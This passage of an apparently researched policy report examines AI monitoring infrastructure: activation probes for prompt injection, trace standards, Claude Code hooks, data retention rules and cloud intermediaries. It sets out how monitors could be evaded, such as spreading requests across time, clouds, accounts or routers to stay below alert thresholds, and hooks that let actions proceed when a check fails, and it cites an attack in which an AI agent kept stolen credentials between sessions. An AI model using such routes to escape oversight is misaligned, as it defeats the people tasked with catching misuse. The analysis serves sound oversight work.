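Storage details can also cause mistakes. *VERS* (2026) notes that vLLM stores two parts of the model's running state separately, so a hook has to add them together. A hook that read only one part could give a probe the wrong numbers without causing an error.

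Plug-ins now solve some of these problems. Ko and colleagues, who maintain one at IBM, build the capture step into the CUDA graphs, and they describe the resulting slowdown as small. A configuration file specifies which internal states the plug-in reads. Their example file for detecting prompt injection lists 41 attention heads (components that determine which earlier words the model draws on) in one of IBM's Granite models. If those heads give too little weight to the original instruction, the prompt may contain an injected one.

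Another probe in the plug-in runs before an agent acts and estimates the probability that the agent's next action follows an instruction hidden in a tool result. This would suit the bank because its agent reads documents from strangers.

The configuration works for only one model, because the 41 heads mean nothing in another. If the bank replaced its Granite model, its engineers would have to identify the relevant heads again and probably retrain any probes. Shared formats can therefore help less with activation monitors than with logs, where a field such as "tool called" means the same thing whichever model made the call.

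They could still standardise where monitors attach. Blum and colleagues reviewed 20 published methods for reading or changing a model's internal states and found that eight attachment points were enough for all of them. They built these points into vLLM, along with a version of FlashAttention that keeps the scores monitors need. They tested ten programs that use these points on four models. The programs added negligible overhead when running and no measurable overhead when installed but inactive. An operator could switch a probe on for a single request, so the bank could use one only when an applicant uploads a document.

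These results come from a prototype and its designers, and future methods may need other attachment points. But the results suggest that engine developers could support most current methods through a fairly small interface.

Vendors that keep their models private could run a customer's probe themselves and return only its score. Sending the customer all the activations would be impractical. A small model with 32 layers and 4,096 two-byte numbers per token in each layer would produce about 5.2 GB for a 20,000-token application, more than a thousand times the size of the average agent trace that Wang, Zhou and colleagues measured. A simple probe is a list of weights, so the vendor wouldn't need to run the customer's code. The vendor might still refuse, because an attacker who could see the scores might learn to evade the probe.

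### Forty adapters or fourteen

Incompatible formats add engineering work because developers have to write adapters, programs that translate one format into another. If 4 vendors each use their own format and 10 monitoring tools have to work with all of them, developers need 40 adapters (4 × 10). With a shared format, each vendor and each tool needs only one, for a total of 14 (4 + 10). A fifth vendor would add 10 adapters without the shared format and 1 with it.

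A shared format reduces the number of adapters mostly at scale. A bank with two vendors and two tools needs four adapters either way, so it has little reason of its own to push for a standard. Partial adoption also helps less than it might seem. If 3 of the 4 vendors and 8 of the 10 tools adopt the shared format, they need 11 adapters between them, but the other 16 combinations still need one each. The total is 27, so adoption by about three-quarters of each group achieves only half of the possible saving.

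A shared format also can't supply missing data. If Google's API returns only a signature, no adapter can turn it into readable reasoning.

### Unfinished standards for traces

The leading candidate for a shared format is OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, which set common names for items such as the model requested, the tokens used and the tool called. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for Generative AI systems* was marked "experimental" in late 2024, and the conventions are still not stable. Greptime (2026), a database company, reported in May that the project had no public timetable for stabilising them. The project has since moved them to their own repository so they can develop separately. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that this repository had no official release as of 21 August.

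According to Greptime, five recent versions of the conventions reorganised the chat history, renamed the field for the model's provider, and added fields for retrieval and reasoning tokens, among other changes. Renaming a field can break a dashboard that searches for the old name.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* advises developers whose software uses version 1.36 or earlier to keep the old names by default and let users opt in to the new ones. This protects existing dashboards, but two programs can both follow the guidance and still produce records that don't match. Vendor-specific rules add more variation, since OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations* "extend and override" the general ones.

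In his blog post *GenAI Semantic Conventions in 2026*, the developer Anhaia claims that libraries that supposedly follow the conventions disagree on six of the most-used fields. In his example, a dashboard that looks up the model under its official field name misses 40% of the records because one library uses another name. The 40% is illustrative and doesn't come from a survey. If the bank searched its logs this way for every decision by a faulty model version, it would find only 60% of them and might not realise any were missing.

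There is little evidence of how widely firms use the conventions. NewReleases' *github vercel/ai @ai-sdk/otel@1.0.0* shows that Vercel's library for building AI applications now reports performance figures in the shared format. *OpenTelemetry Semantic Conventions Extension for Large Language Models* covers a package that Kleinman, Gazit and Friedman maintain, which adds its own fields and was still getting new releases in March 2026. Both sources suggest that developers are interested in the format, but neither shows how many deployments produce traces that another company could read.

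OpenTelemetry's conventions also cover the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to outside tools. Greptime says this coverage was added in version 1.39 and was also still in development in May. A standard record of MCP calls would help investigators, but it wouldn't show whether the tool's server was trustworthy.

Claude Code addresses part of that problem. MCP tools trigger the same hooks as built-in tools, and recent versions also send the hook the server's name and the source of its definition. Anthropic recommends basing trust on the source, presumably because anyone can give a server a reassuring name.

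A missing login can also cause a check to fail. A hook in Claude Code can call a checking tool on an MCP server, but it can't start the login process. If nobody has logged in to the server and it isn't connected, the hook reports an error and the agent's action goes ahead. Anthropic offers an option to block the action on failure for hooks that run a script or send a web request, but not for hooks that call an MCP tool.

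Neither the conventions nor the hooks make a log hard to falsify. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* proposes a trace format that would help. Each record contains the event type, the time, the content and a hash calculated partly from the previous record's hash, so tampering shows up much as it does in the linked manifests of Content Credentials. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so an auditor would need a copy of the latest hash saved before the tampering. The paper calls for shared formats of this kind but does not report that firms use them.

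### Whether to fix the format now

Waiting has had some benefits. A format frozen in late 2024 would have missed the later additions for MCP, retrieval and reasoning tokens, which matter to anyone reconstructing what an agent did. Developers might have added those fields later, but reorganising a chat history that thousands of programs already read is much harder than adding a field.

A mistake adds less engineering work than it first appears to. If a redesign forces everyone to replace their adapters once, the shared format takes 28 adapters instead of 14, which is still fewer than 40. A second redesign would bring the total to 42. This comparison understates the case for the shared format because it leaves out the changes vendors make to their private formats, each of which can affect ten adapters.

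A more serious danger is that firms keep a poor design because they would have to coordinate to replace it. Suppose the format identified the model but not the individual agent. The bank could not tell its forty onboarding agents apart in a trace that passed through other firms, and no firm could fix this alone by adding a field if the others ignored it. If a law recognised the format, it would be even harder to change.

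The best compromise is probably to freeze a small core and let the rest change. Anhaia lists eleven fields that had not changed in a year, and the names of hook events and decisions may be ready to freeze too, since separate coding agents already share them. Fields for reasoning and for handoffs between agents could stay experimental until vendors settle on what they will expose. A stable core would let the bank's tools rely on the basic facts of each call while developers debate the rest.

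OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* still makes capturing prompts and answers optional, so even a finished format would leave firms to decide how much to record. Two firms could follow the standard exactly, yet only one might have a record of what the agent read before it rejected the baker.

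## Privacy duties, secrecy and the legal risk of keeping records

A bank with no record of what its agent read may have decided not to keep one, because such records can create legal duties, attract thieves and help someone sue the bank. The onboarding agents' traces in the earlier example contain passport numbers, lending rules and evidence of the bank's mistakes. Storage cost is an unlikely reason, since keeping a full year of those traces would cost about $210 a month.

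### Data-protection rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a firm to collect personal data for a stated purpose, keep no more than that purpose requires, and delete the data when the purpose ends. People can ask a firm to erase their data, though it may refuse in some cases, such as when it needs the data for a legal claim. For example, if a baker sends a bank her passport to open an account, and the bank also wants to search her file for signs of an attack on its AI agent, it has to justify that second use and set a time limit for it.

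Agents make deletion harder because they copy data. If the framework resends the case history with every model call, a full log of a 30-call application could contain the baker's passport number about 30 times. The gateway and the cloud platform may each hold another set of copies. To honour one erasure request, the bank would have to find every copy, including those in other firms' logs.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt Anthropic's strongest models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR. This overstates the GDPR's restrictions, because the regulation protects personal data rather than business secrets and allows storage for a justified purpose and a limited time.

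Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes more specific obstacles. Some firms must follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. A firm that gives a new supplier access to its data also has to notify its own customers and change contracts. These obstacles depend on who holds the log, so they may disappear if someone else holds it.

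### Zero data retention and trade secrets

Many firms avoid the problem with zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store the customer's prompts and outputs. OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it keeps neither after processing a request (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Customers need OpenAI's approval and become responsible for making sure their users follow its policies. Amazon Bedrock customers can block every form of retention across their organisation, according to InfoQ (2026).

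OpenAI's API documentation lists exceptions to zero data retention. The company keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Some services aren't eligible, so if the bank built its onboarding agent on OpenAI's agents endpoint, OpenAI could store the agent's working data until the bank deleted it. Outside tools that the agent reaches through MCP have their own retention policies. OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention for a particular model and customer, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep flagged content and have people review it.

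Customers want these contracts partly because they fear losing trade secrets. The bank's prompts might contain its lending rules, and the model's reasoning would show how those rules apply to a borderline case. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that some executives expect their know-how to reach competitors, or expect the AI companies to build competing products. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned that customers give up proprietary knowledge in addition to the money they pay for intelligence.

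Microsoft sells AI products, so it has a commercial interest in this warning, and both OpenAI and Anthropic state that they do not train on business customers' data without permission. A cautious firm may still prefer zero retention because it can't inspect the developer's servers to confirm how the developer uses the logs.

### The preservation order against OpenAI

Logs can also become evidence against the company that kept them. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that it had illegally used millions of the newspaper's articles to train models. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The order covered temporary chats and API outputs, which OpenAI had previously deleted after 30 days.

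The order's scope depended on the customer's contract. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to ordinary API customers. It did not apply to the Enterprise and Edu plans. API customers with zero data retention were also unaffected, because OpenAI had no data of theirs to preserve.

OpenAI objected that the order was difficult to engineer and conflicted with the GDPR. According to Dataconomy, Judge Sidney Stein rejected both arguments and pointed out that OpenAI's terms of service allow it to preserve data for legal reasons. A company's promise to delete data therefore doesn't cover data that its terms allow it to keep for legal reasons.

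OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). It no longer had to keep the logs it had set aside from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, but it had to keep the rest and continue preserving output from accounts linked to dozens of listed website domains.

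The plaintiffs also wanted logs that predated the preservation order. In November 2025, OpenAI was appealing a ruling that it hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI estimated that preparing 20 million logs would take about twelve weeks, The Decoder reports.

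In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing copyrighted books and articles, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. When a firm adds a guardrail, its logs from before that date may therefore look worse than its later ones.

A record can also help its owner in court. Suppose, using invented figures, that a complete trace saves the bank $1 million in a lawsuit if it shows that the agent behaved properly, and costs the bank an extra $2 million if it shows a fault. The bank then gains from keeping traces only if it expects them to be favourable in more than two-thirds of lawsuits. Firms with the least reliable agents would therefore have the strongest reason not to keep records.

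US courts can penalise a firm that fails to preserve relevant electronic records once it expects a lawsuit, so deleting traces after a dispute begins is risky. A firm that never made the records usually doesn't face that risk. A cautious legal department may therefore prefer never to turn logging on.

A large store of prompts is also a target for thieves. The Decoder reports that OpenAI warned in the Times case that keeping logs for longer would create new risks of a data breach. A bank that receives 5,000 applications a day and keeps traces for a year holds about 1.8 million applications at any time. Keeping traces for only 30 days would reduce that to 150,000, so a single breach could expose 92% fewer applications.

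### Misuse spread over many sessions

Deleting everything immediately would reduce the exposure further, but it would also prevent a monitor from connecting one session with the next. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also become visible only across many requests. The use of stolen passwords and keys can be hard to detect from a single request too, because a thief's request can look like the customer's own.

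A monitor that discards each request and its result can't add up weak evidence across a user's requests. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of an honest user's requests and 5% of an attacker's. A single flag is poor evidence, but over 400 requests, the honest user would average 4 flags and the attacker 20. If the flags are independent, a monitor that keeps count and alerts at 12 flags would catch the attacker about 98% of the time and wrongly report fewer than one in 1,000 honest users.

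Detection also depends on the length of the window. If the attacker spread the same 400 requests over ten months, any 30-day window would contain about 40 requests and an average of two flags, fewer flags than the honest user who sent 400 requests in a month would have. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argued for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing that detection specifically needs 30 days.

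From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30-day data retention for its strongest models on every platform that offers them. In its risk report, quoted in Business Today's *Zero retention vs data logs*, the company predicted that the decision would be unpopular and would threaten its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but judged retention essential for catching attacks that span multiple requests.

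The prediction was accurate. An adviser to companies adopting AI told Forlini that many of them had "an almost allergic reaction", and Willing reports that Microsoft was among the companies that restricted internal use. On 19 August, OpenAI said it would continue to offer zero data retention for its most advanced models. It agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks show up only across several interactions, but planned to detect them without giving its staff access to customers' content.

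Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use the models with zero data retention for their own internal applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Real-time classifiers would still check their traffic, but Anthropic had temporarily given up storing their data, which it considered essential. These customers may be low-risk firms, though Anthropic had cited the theft of enterprise customers' credentials as a reason to retain data.

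### Letting the customer hold the log

Both companies' new systems move the log to storage that the customer controls.

| Arrangement | Who stores prompts and answers | Who can review flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | Nobody at the provider, with few exceptions | Nobody, unless the customer kept a copy |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud platform | A small group of approved reviewers |
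| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys | The customer's staff; OpenAI sees only the type and severity of the alert |

Under Anthropic's system, automated software reads a rolling window of the customer's traffic. If it detects a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses, for the customer's security team to investigate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that a public beta opened in November. As an example of what the system is meant to catch, it describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

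This largely solves the confidentiality problem, but the customer now has to staff the alert queue, and reviewers can cost more than the monitor. It also works badly if the customer is the attacker, since the alert goes to the suspect. OpenAI can still suspend an account based on an alert's type and severity. Neither company explained in its announcement whether its software can compare traffic from different customers, which would matter if an attacker had stolen credentials from several of them.

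The legal risk passes to whoever stores the data. If the bank stores the log, a court can order the bank to preserve it, and a thief can steal it. A firm that chose zero retention mainly to avoid creating evidence would therefore gain little from either system.

### Keeping less

Redaction removes names and numbers before storage. Redacted logs still work well for checking which tools an agent called. But if the agent misread the baker's passport number, replacing the number with a placeholder would erase the mistake from the log. Similarly, removing addresses would hide the fact that an agent had turned down sound applicants from one district. The bank could keep the removed details in a separate locked file, but the GDPR would still apply to them.

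Another compromise is to delete most records quickly and keep flagged ones for longer. Anthropic deletes retained conversations after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. The record of a harm is lost if nobody notices the harm in that time, and a rejected applicant might not complain for months. If only one alert in a hundred is real, as in the earlier example, 99% of flagged records would be harmless but still kept for longer unless reviewers cleared them promptly. Some deployers also could not apply a 30-day limit to their own logs, because the EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for high-risk systems.

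A tamper-evident log, like the chained format described earlier, can hold a hash of each record instead of the record. The bank would keep the baker's file and give an outside auditor only the hash, which would let the auditor detect any later change to the file. The bank could also delete the file without breaking the chain.

Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* recommends signing each action with a key that the agent doesn't hold and storing the receipts out of the agent's reach. A signed chain of receipts would be harder to dispute than ordinary logs. But courts regularly accept ordinary business records, so the author, who is building such a tool, goes too far in claiming that logs have no value as evidence if someone could have altered them unnoticed.

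A monitor can't use fingerprints to look for misuse because it needs the text itself. Fingerprints can also leak information. If the bank hashed the baker's passport number without first mixing in a secret random value, a laptop could recover the number within minutes by hashing all one billion possible nine-digit numbers and checking which one matches.

Aggregated analysis keeps counts and discards the text. This is enough for the 12-flag rule, which needs only the number of flags on each account. But a reviewer who sees only that number can't distinguish an attacker from a chemistry teacher, and the provider can't run a better classifier on old traffic. The rule could also miss an attacker who divided the 400 requests among twenty accounts, because each account would average only one flag.

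Secure hardware could let a monitor read all of customers' content without exposing it to staff. The monitor would run in a trusted execution environment, so customers could check which code had read their data. At present, customers of either new system have to rely mainly on the developer's assurance that only automated software reads their content. Even with secure hardware, they would have to trust the chipmaker, and engineers who couldn't see the text would find it harder to diagnose the monitor's mistakes.

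### The objection to reading every query

Some object to the monitoring itself, regardless of who holds the log. Ansari notes that monitoring each query affects users' privacy much more directly than overseeing a training run does, and that the law in this area is less developed than the technology.

People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts, marriages and politics. A monitor that reads every query searches them all without any reason for suspicion. People who know this may stop asking, including some who badly need help. The system could also be used against new targets. Some monitors already take a written policy as input, so a government looking for people planning a protest might only need to have the policy rewritten.

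The recent improvements mostly protect companies. The preservation order exempted ChatGPT's Enterprise plan but covered people on the free plan. Anthropic's 30-day rule changed nothing for its consumer plans, because the company already retained those conversations. Customer-held storage may even reduce an employee's privacy, since her employer controls her stored conversations.

Defenders of monitoring reply that software reading a message is less intrusive than a person reading it. Anthropic's staff cannot open retained conversations by default, and the company records every access in a log that reviewers cannot alter. These measures reduce the intrusion, but a false flag can still lead to a stranger reading a private conversation.

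Classifiers already read every query, even under zero data retention, so supporters of monitoring across sessions can also argue that it only adds a memory of earlier queries. That memory matters a great deal, because a month of someone's questions can reveal far more than any single one.

A better reply is that attacks also violate their victims' privacy. The roughly 50 organisations in the attack that Anthropic documented presumably held personal data about many people who had never used the attacker's model. This justifies more monitoring where a model can do serious damage, and it supports Anthropic's decision to limit the 30-day rule to its strongest models. It doesn't justify keeping everyone's conversations with weaker ones. There is also still a danger that the monitor will be used to look for new things. A published list of what it looks for, checked by an independent auditor, would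 be a better safeguard against this than the developer's word.

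## Cloud platforms, gateways and agent frameworks as gatekeepers

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule also covered customers who reached its models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so those companies had to decide how to carry it out. They are intermediaries between the model developer and the user, as are gateways, agent frameworks and app stores. An intermediary that customers can't easily avoid is a gatekeeper, because it can set conditions for using a model.

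An intermediary has four powers over a safety mechanism. It can decide whether the mechanism is on by default, pass its data to other firms or drop it, require customers by contract to accept the mechanism, and refuse to serve customers who don't. Between them, Amazon and Google have used all four powers.

### Logs that start switched off

Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets Bedrock customers log every model call. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, the log can hold the full request and response, plus metadata, but it is "disabled by default". Customers have to store it in the same account and region as the calls, so a bank with agents in three regions would have to set up and combine three logs.

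Defaults matter because many customers never change them. Suppose 70% of the firms on a platform keep the default logging setting, and half of the rest choose to log. Then 15% of firms keep a log if logging is off by default, compared with 85% if it is on. For a mechanism with network effects, that change would be enough to pass the 33.5% tipping point in the earlier illustration.

AWS's choice is still defensible, because full logging for everyone would copy prompts containing passport numbers into storage that some customers didn't know they had and would have to pay for. Recording only the time, model and length of each call by default would avoid most of this problem and still show when the bank's agents were active, though not what they had read.

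Agent frameworks have more influence here, since whoever operates the framework can stop a tool call. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for building agents mostly offer guardrails as optional modules. The platform's operator knows which tools a customer has connected, even though it can't know whether the customer is building a meeting summariser or an agent that opens bank accounts. It could switch on an approval step by default whenever someone connects a payment tool, and let the customer switch it off, so that customers would go without the step only if they chose to.

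### Who receives the data

Before June 2026, model developers never saw the prompts that customers sent through Bedrock. InfoQ reports that this guarantee got Bedrock through procurement and legal review. When Claude Fable 5 arrived, AWS required Bedrock customers who wanted to use the model to switch on a setting that let AWS share their data with Anthropic.

AWS has since stopped sharing prompts and outputs with Anthropic. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps them for up to 30 days, and its own staff may review them. The old setting still exists but no longer shares anything.

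The position at Google is less clear. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, customers must enable data sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, but Anthropic states that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's tools analyse the data without moving it, but a bank's compliance officer would have to confirm that.

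Keeping data inside each cloud makes the models easier for a bank to adopt, but it splits the evidence of an attack spread across clouds. In the earlier example, a monitor that alerted at 12 flags caught about 98% of attackers who sent 400 requests. An attacker who sent 200 requests through each of two clouds would average 10 flags at each. If the clouds didn't share their counts, the attacker would escape detection at both about half the time.

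Anthropic's new safeguards only partly solve this. As Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. If it finds a problem, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, though Anthropic can't see the underlying data. Anthropic could compare alerts from two clouds, but an attacker who stayed below the alert threshold on both would trigger none.

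Routers can hide even more. A router is a gateway that chooses among several models for each request, and it may send all its customers' traffic through a single account with each model developer. Suppose 1,000 people each send 400 requests through such an account, and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of them. The developer sees about 4,000 flags, a total that would typically vary by about 60 through chance alone. An attacker who produces 20 flags instead of the expected 4 adds only 16, which the developer wouldn't notice.

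The router could fix this by attaching a stable pseudonym to each user's requests. The developer could then count flags per user without learning anyone's name. Without pseudonyms, the developer's main sanction is to suspend the router's whole account, which would cut off 999 honest users to stop one attacker. The router can also count flags itself, and can do this better than a developer if the attacker uses models from several developers. But the router has to pay for the monitor, and may lose a paying customer each time the monitor catches an attacker.

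### A requirement that resellers must pass on

Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* is a contract that customers must accept before they can use models that Google designates as "Advanced AI". By accepting, the customer instructs Google to store prompts and outputs outside the customer's account for up to 30 days and to review them with software or, where necessary, with staff. An administrator accepts the addendum once for each project. A customer can prevent acceptance by restricting who has permission to give it.

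The terms have already become looser. Google Cloud's version of 27 May 2026 allowed 60 days, the figure in Ansari's survey. The version of 30 July cut this to 30 days and allowed Google to agree to other arrangements in writing. Some developers also exempt projects they approve by offering zero data retention for particular models.

If an integrator resells these models, the addendum can require it to impose equivalent obligations on its customers and give Google the right to enforce them. The bank could therefore be subject to Google's logging rules through an integrator's contract, even if it had never dealt with Google.

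A similar clause could help with traces if each supplier required the next to forward the trace number and keep its part of the record. Google's clause only gives Google the right to store and review what reaches it. It doesn't require the integrator to identify the person behind each request.

### Refusing the request

AWS enforces its retention rule in software. Each model on Bedrock has a list of allowed retention settings. For each request, Bedrock uses the setting on the customer's project if there is one, otherwise the setting on the customer's account in that region, or the model's default if neither is set. If the resulting setting is less permissive than the model requires, Bedrock returns an error without running the model.

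| Customer's setting | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No retention | Runs, nothing kept for review | Refused |
| Model's default | Runs, nothing kept for review | Refused |
| Review by AWS | Runs, nothing kept for review | Runs, text kept for up to 30 days and open to review |

The bank could allow review for one project and keep zero retention everywhere else. If it blocked retention across the whole organisation, its staff couldn't use Fable 5.1.

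Refusal is the strongest of the four powers because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering a setting. Everyone who uses Fable 5.1 on Bedrock has accepted retention, except customers with an approved exemption. Retention doesn't give the bank its own log, though. AWS warns that it may keep some responses for safety review and that the customer can't retrieve them, and the customer's own call log is off by default. AWS could therefore have a month of evidence about the onboarding agent while the bank has none.

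An app store can also refuse, but it has less information because it reviews an app before release and never sees the prompts that people later type into it. A harmless-looking photo editor can send pictures to a server that makes fake nudes, and its developer can change what the server does without submitting a new version of the app. The store can test the app again or respond to complaints, but its main sanction is to remove the app. The developer may then be able to offer the same service on a website.

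### Google's rules for its own and rivals' models

Google sells its own models alongside those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and applies different monitoring rules to them.

| | Ordinary Google models | Google's frontier models | Advanced AI from Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Google logs | Prompts, if a classifier detects suspicious activity | It may log prompts and responses | All prompts and responses |
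| Longest retention | 90 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Where the log is stored | In the customer's chosen region | Inside the customer's environment | Outside the customer's account |
| Customers with a negotiated master agreement | Exempt from this logging by default | Exempt from human review by default | Google staff may review flagged prompts |

The last column covers every version of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and of OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. The middle column covers only one model, a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser restrictions on cybersecurity work. A bank that had a master agreement and wanted to avoid outside review would have a reason to choose Google's model over a competitor's, regardless of which was safer.

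This doesn't prove that Google designed the rules to favour its own products. Anthropic itself requires retention for its strongest models, and extra terms may be needed when a second company is involved. That explanation is less convincing for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI offers zero data retention directly to eligible customers. OpenAI might have asked Google for the logging anyway. Google could settle the question by publishing its criteria for designating a model and applying them to its own models, but in the addendum it promises only 30 days' notice before adding a generally available feature.

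The exemptions for master agreements depend on the type of contract a customer has, so a large customer can receive less scrutiny than a small one doing the same work. A large firm may have its own security team, but anyone using its stolen credentials would also benefit from the exemption.

### What an intermediary gains and loses

Fees give a platform some reason to develop safety mechanisms, but they also discourage customers from adopting them. AWS charges for Bedrock's output filter, while OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free. Anthropic doesn't charge for its new safeguards, although customers who keep the log in their own cloud account pay the cloud provider to store, read and transfer it. Anthropic expects the storage fees to be "immaterial", according to Metz.

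Losing customers is probably a bigger concern. Suppose a platform earns $100 million a year from a model, and compulsory logging would save it $2 million in the costs of abuse and investigations. If 5% of the business moved to a platform without the rule, it would lose $5 million and end up $3 million worse off. So it would wait for its rivals to require logging too, even if it thought logging was a good idea.

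If a model developer sets the same rule on every cloud, as Anthropic did, no cloud can attract customers by dropping it. But customers can still choose another developer's model, so OpenAI put pressure on Anthropic by offering zero data retention.

Competition had more effect on who held the log than on whether one was kept. Metz reports that customers of Anthropic's new system must still retain prompts and responses for 30 days. OpenAI is now testing a further step called private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even while its models process them. Monitoring could continue under private inference if the monitor ran inside the same protected environment.

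A cloud platform also has a reason to stay neutral between the developers whose models it sells, because customers want to change models without a new company seeing their data. When AWS began sharing Fable 5 traffic with Anthropic, the security analysts at Securosis wrote that Bedrock's neutrality was gone and that "the broker is now a passthrough", although they acknowledged that the requirement was Anthropic's. AWS later decided to review the data itself, which removed the cause of that complaint, but some customers may not trust AWS to do the review.

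Liability can push an intermediary toward monitoring or away from it. Ignoring abuse risks lawsuits and regulation, but a platform that reviews traffic may learn of a crime and find it harder to plead ignorance. The companies seem to have considered this in their contracts. Google's addendum and AWS's retention rules both describe storage as done on the customer's instructions, which probably helps Google and AWS argue that they process personal data on the customer's behalf. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* state that Anthropic isn't responsible for the cloud platforms. If a monitor on Bedrock missed an attack, the customer, AWS and Anthropic could each point to a clause that made someone else responsible.

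### Cloud companies as regulators' intermediaries

So far, these companies have used their powers mainly to enforce their own rules. Ansari describes a proposal by Lennart Heim and co-authors under which compute providers, the firms that supply computing power, would help enforce government rules. They would act as securers, record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers. An earlier variant by Janet Egan and Heim would have the US government require "know your customer" checks for advanced AI development, like the identity checks banks use to prevent money laundering.

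Egan and Heim focused on training. A developer that trains a leading model rents a huge number of chips for weeks, so a provider has few such customers and can identify them easily. Laws also focus on training. Ansari compares three sets of rules with compute thresholds, from the EU, the US (since revoked) and the UK, and none of them mentions inference, the running of a finished model. Yet a developer can sometimes get similar results from a smaller training run by letting the model reason for longer or make repeated attempts at each question. In Ansari's example, this reduces the training compute from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

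Extending the proposal to inference means far more requests, many of them sent by software. The following estimates assume a platform that handles a billion calls a day, with 20 kilobytes of text per call.

| Role | What the provider would do | Effect of a billion calls a day |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and customers' data from theft | Small, because it protects systems rather than individual calls |
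| Record-keeper | Keep information that regulators may need | About $15,000 a month to store 30 days of text |
| Verifier | Check that customers are doing what they claim | More than 10,000 full-time reviewers |
| Enforcer | Block or suspend customers who break the rules | Software can do this, but its mistakes affect more honest customers |

Record-keeping is cheap at the storage price assumed earlier, because the full 30 days of text would come to only 600 terabytes. This leaves out the cost of making the text searchable. Verification is expensive because people would have to review false alerts. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce a million of them a day, and each would take someone five minutes to review. Better monitors could cut that number sharply. Even so, a law requiring providers to keep records would be much easier to follow than one requiring them to understand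 what every customer was doing.

Identity checks also scale well, because the provider checks accounts rather than calls. If the platform had 100,000 business accounts and verifying each one cost $100 a year, it would spend $10 million a year, or about 0.003 cents per call.

Deciding whom to check is the harder problem. A scheme that covers model training can concentrate on the biggest spenders, but a dangerous request to a finished model may cost almost nothing. At 5 cents each, 400 jailbreak attempts cost $20, so a provider that checked only accounts spending more than $10,000 a month would miss an attacker who spent only that much.

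Providers could instead base the checks on what a model can do, as Google's terms already do in one case. Recent versions of Claude Opus and Sonnet count as Advanced AI only when a customer uses them within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Customers who want that access therefore have to enrol and accept the logging, but most other customers of those models do not.

Verifying the account holder doesn't identify the user. The cloud platform knows who the bank is, and banking rules require the bank to check the baker's identity, but a start-up that offers a free chatbot may know only a user's email address. Know-your-customer rules for inference would therefore have to apply to integrators and routers as well as to cloud companies, which would make the rules more intrusive and harder to enforce. They also wouldn't stop someone who had stolen a verified customer's key.

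### Private power over everyone else's rules

One objection is that this gives a few companies too much control. Nearly all of the thirty agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so three developers could change the conditions for almost the whole group. For example, under Anthropic's terms, the retention rule for its most capable models, which it calls "covered models", overrides any earlier promise of zero data retention.

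The reversal of Anthropic's policy shows that large customers can limit this power. Anthropic designed the replacement with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. As Help Net Security points out, this was a self-selected group of large buyers. Small integrators had less influence, and there is no sign that Anthropic consulted people like the baker, whose data is in the logs.

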